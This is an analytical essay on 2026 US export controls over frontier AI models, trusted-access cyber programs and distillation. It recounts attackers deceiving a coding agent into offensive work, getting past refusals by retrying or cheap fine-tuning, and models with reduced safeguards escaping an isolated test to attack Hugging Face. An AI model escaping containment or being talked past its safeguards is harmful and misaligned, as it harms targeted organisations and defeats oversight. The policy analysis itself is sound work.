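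To use these powers, Commerce had to treat a model as an item it could control. The obvious category is "technology", which the EAR define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) objects that the letter never identified that other item. The definition includes the word "models", but the firm traces that wording to at least 1996, long before AI models like Fable 5 existed.

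Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit the definition best. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee the weights, that could well be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would not have affected ordinary users.

Rozenshtein also considers whether a single answer could count as technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign customer how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be information necessary to develop that tool, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves, not their answers, and that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it. Treating answers as technology would suit a much narrower order, requiring a license only for answers that help someone develop a controlled item. Such an order would have left nearly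 all uses of Fable 5 unrestricted, and the model's classifiers were already designed to block many of the answers that would have needed a license.

Commerce also had to show that answering a question exports the model. Since 2009, BIS had told companies that using computing remotely was generally not an export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release technology, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable 5 customer sees the text the model produces, but not its weights, design or source code.

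The government's best reply is probably that distillation can slowly transfer the technology to users who only have access to the model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Recovering source code this way is possible but laborious, and the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison weakens the government's case, but it somewhat understates the danger because distillation has already helped developers build competing models.

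Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exemption for published software, since so many people could use Fable 5. That argument seems weaker, because customers did not receive a copy they could pass on.

The last difficulty was that Section 744.22 deals with the military intelligence of particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to require licenses worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds "is without precedent". In the government's defense, the section covers the risk of diversion, and an officer in Beijing can reach an American website through a computer in Denmark. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service that a foreign army might want.

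Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on June 15, before the text of the letter was public. Harvard Law Review later had the text and found the authority "novel and uncertain". Its assessment is more convincing, especially on whether access is an export.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

A court nearly had to decide the matter. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases, and some of its developers worked remotely from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

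Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. This resembles Daniel Bernstein's argument in the 1990s that source code is speech. The "informational materials" argument might not have helped Legion much, because Lutnick had relied on the export control act, not emergency powers.

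Anthropic, which was still negotiating, responded to news of the suit by saying it was "grateful to the administration", as Gizmodo reports. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane (2026). No judge ruled on Legion's arguments, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

### Deciding by private letter

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the procedure in section 4817, which they read as requiring it to consult other departments and give public notice before identifying an emerging technology.

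According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as license applications. That may be right for section 744.22(b), which authorizes such letters, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817 without following that section's own procedure. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

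Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's June 2 executive order. The possibility of such limits puts pressure on companies to follow it.

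The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the case for acting quickly: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Speed matters because the government cannot take back a software flaw once a foreign agency has found it. A public rule would have taken months and alerted attackers to the existence of a weakness.

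But stopping everything also hurt security. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. AI Village, a security group that helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that governments may regulate their companies but wants a more transparent process. Defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and the order took Mythos 5 away from the specialists Anthropic had chosen for that work. Lutnick could have exempted them on June 12, since Anthropic already knew who they were. He did so two weeks later, which suggests that the first version was broader than the danger required.

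Mayer Brown proposes a more orderly approach for future cases. Once Commerce knows which technical features concern it, BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 series, the temporary category it used for satellite-image software in 2020. All developers could then check their models against the same description, and nobody could complain that BIS had singled out one company.

The description would be hard to write. BIS defined the satellite software by four functions, but a general model has too many to list. A threshold for training compute would be simple but would miss efficiently trained models. A hacking test would measure the danger more directly, but the result would depend on the safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could get very different scores despite having the same weights. BIS would have to decide whether it was controlling the weights or the service that customers receive. Even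 if the entry were well written, Congress or a court would still have to decide whether answering a customer in Toronto counts as an export.

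## Opening model abilities to vetted users

On June 26, 2026, two of the most capable American models became available to short lists of approved users. The Commerce Department let listed organizations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 without a license, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners. Anthropic was under a legal order, while OpenAI was responding to a government request that no published rule required it to accept.

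Both were forms of trusted access, an arrangement that gives vetted users model abilities withheld from others. Trusted access can be more granular than any chip rule because the developer handles every request and can answer one customer while refusing another, though little of it is set out in law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the users | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for Mythos 5, June 26 to 30 | Commerce Department | Binding, with penalties for serving others without a license |
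| First release of GPT-5.6 | Apparently OpenAI, which told the government who was taking part | No published legal requirement |
| Framework under the June 2 executive order | Developers and the government together | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | The company's own terms |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Anthropic | The company's own terms |

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests and a threshold for identifying these models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order does not define these models by training compute, which would miss efficiently trained ones.

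A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

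All of this is voluntary for developers. The order says that nothing in its section on these models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing one. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. Ten days later, Commerce did require licenses for two models, citing the 2018 export control act.

That made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, later called the system "voluntary" in name only. Both are largely right about the pressure on the biggest developers. An informal request is also harder to challenge in court than a license requirement. Legion LegalTech could ask a judge to cancel the letter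 to Anthropic, but OpenAI's customers had no comparable order to challenge.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models before their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these are also voluntary.

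### From OpenAI's staged release to a secret framework

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, then limited the first release to partners at the government's request. OpenAI's announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". According to Axios, OpenAI said the government reviews were not sustainable. The Foundation for American Innovation understood the partners to be American companies, so a bank in Frankfurt had to wait for GPT-5.6 as it did for Mythos 5. By late November, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, among those available to ordinary users with standard safeguards.

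The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline, but The Next Web reports that it would not say what the framework contained. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set rules for confidentiality and security while the government had a model, and to identify the trusted partners. Technology companies met at the White House the next day. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the partners were. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper open models would be exempt.

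CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government had still not published the framework in September. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies that want to protect their own power grids need an answer.

There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. Nvidia designed the H20 around published limits, but a developer cannot easily tune a model to fall just short of a test it has never seen. This argument does not justify hiding the procedure, because the government could say how long a decision takes and how a company can contest it without revealing any test questions.

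In a separate agreement on September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies adopted voluntary safety standards that included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On December 3, the government's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of this "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines cover how companies control their models, not who may use which abilities.

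The repeatable process OpenAI wanted may exist for the companies that have seen the framework. Nobody else can check whether the government treats developers with equally capable models alike, which was one of the main complaints about the June order to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defense, such as analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks and checking that a repair works. Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new flaws. Approved users mostly get the same models as everyone else, but the models refuse fewer of their requests. The table gives four examples from OpenAI's help page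 in late November.

| Model | Ordinary users | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the identity check includes a government ID. They also need a physical security key, a small device they must have to log in, so a stolen password alone does not give access to the account. Companies go through a separate review of their security work, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. The application form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*,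 asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one.

OpenAI's help pages do not limit the program to Americans, but the company's identity-verification and eligibility requirements exclude applicants from some regions. A security researcher's chance of approval can depend on where they live, though no BIS rule requires this.

After approval, a company's administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and it applies only to requests for which someone has turned it on. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved network addresses. Approval does not exempt customers from OpenAI's usual data storage, and OpenAI's filters can still block a request or send it to a weaker model.

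Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. License Exception ACE has a similar condition about the owner's permission. OpenAI can suspend an account much faster than BIS can prosecute an exporter, but like BIS, it usually cannot see whether the owner has given permission.

Vetting can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process, and asked the users to apply again. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had turned them away even though they had passed the identity check and Anthropic's verification program had accepted them instantly. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override such decisions. One complaint does not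 show how common wrongful refusals are, but a freelance researcher who has no other way to get these abilities has little recourse.

### Anthropic's Glasswing

Anthropic gives Glasswing members Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking. It has no intermediate tiers like OpenAI's.

This arrangement limits access to a few users but does not finely control which abilities they get. It suits a small group that Anthropic knows well. But if a member were careless, an intruder could gain all of the model's hacking abilities with one stolen login, whereas an intruder using a stolen Blue account would still face standard safeguards on OpenAI's strongest model.

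Since Commerce withdrew the license requirement, the choice of partners, foreign ones included, has again been Anthropic's.

### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

These programs are much harder to run because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. A defender who suspects a flaw in a program first finds an input that makes the program crash, then works out whether an attacker could use the crash to take control, which often means writing at least part of an attack. After repairing the code, the defender runs the attack again to check that it fails. A criminal does the same work up to the repair, then uses the attack on someone else's computer.

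A developer could allow the first steps and refuse the later ones, as OpenAI's tiers do to some extent. But stopping early leaves the defender unsure which of a hundred crashes to fix first. Even a repair can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the same properties of a model, such as its understanding of code, help both attackers and defenders.

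An attacker can also lie about the purpose of a request. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. A model given only the request has no good way to detect this lie. An identity check helps because it ties the request to a person or company with something to lose.

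Vetting users does not ensure that they keep control of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's own staff, whom it knows at least as well as any customer, ran several of its models with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test. The models escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort, partly by using open-weight models. Restrictions on closed models therefore need to give defenders access quickly, or defenders will depend on whatever open-weight models they can download.

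### What the error rates leave out

A useful error rate for these safeguards would include both the share of harmful requests they let through and the share of harmless ones they block. OpenAI's guides to Daybreak give neither figure. The company says only that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic's published figures for Fable 5 do not provide the missing data. The share of sessions in which its safeguards intervened includes both real attacks and harmless work, and the improved classifier's 99 percent success rate applies to only one technique.

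A filter that stops nearly every attempt can still be poor protection against a persistent attacker. If it stopped 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Britain's AI Security Institute got past occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by trying again a few times. A developer can close an account after repeated refusals, and identity checks help because an anonymous user could open another.

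### What Kimi K3 can do without permission

Limits on a closed model matter only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests.

ExploitBench, the test on 41 browser flaws, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The second test is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

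| Result | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws for which the model ran any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. Its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected companies more than to a well-run bank. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

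Switching off the American models' safeguards was the right way to measure what those models can do, but an attacker without trusted access does not get that version. Someone whose requests Fable 5 keeps refusing may find K3 more useful, even though it is weaker. Trusted access therefore mainly keeps attackers from using abilities that K3 lacks, such as taking full control through a browser flaw. Refusing to help ordinary users with tasks K3 does well inconveniences defenders and does little to stop attackers.

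Moonshot later released K3's weights, according to TechInformed, so nobody can now close an attacker's account or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long closed models stay ahead. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On that basis, open models would have been expected to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models from April 2026, between August and November. But AISI warns against such forecasts because those two models were unusually large advances, and K3 suggests the warning was sensible.

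Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users to places where nobody can monitor them. Gomes adds that closed models have a similar weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI can inspect or withdraw that service, while Moonshot cannot recall model weights it has released. But Gomes's main argument supports trusted access over a simple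 ban, since a defender with a Daybreak account has less reason to turn to an unmonitored model.

### Distillation

A developer can also gain some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Answers that include reasoning steps are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so the new model learns little about abilities that never appear in them. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from American models, those models' safeguards would have withheld most examples of finished attacks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and K3 may just have had less training on exploits. The possibility still gives developers another reason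 to vet users before giving them unfiltered answers.

Distillation is hard to detect because each request can look like ordinary work. Someone who wanted a million answers could spread the requests over 10,000 accounts, at 100 requests each, which is fewer than many programmers make in a week. Developers can use classifiers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and look for similar questions across accounts. Identity checks make it much harder to open thousands of accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not require ordinary customers to pass checks as strict as Daybreak's. Gomes also lists watermarks (hidden patterns that can show where an answer came from) and legal liability for copying. Both work only after the copying has happened, and an American judgment may have little effect on a company in Beijing.

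The government has left much of this work to the developers. The June 2 order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it contains no specific measure against distillation. It directs prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, but a distiller with a paid account may not have broken into any computer system. The June license requirement made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for 18 days, which also stopped foreigners from distilling it during that time.

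If companies' filtering and account checks contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, they have slowed a foreign developer without requiring any customer to get a license. These defenses will probably work less well as Chinese models improve and their developers can generate more of their own training examples.
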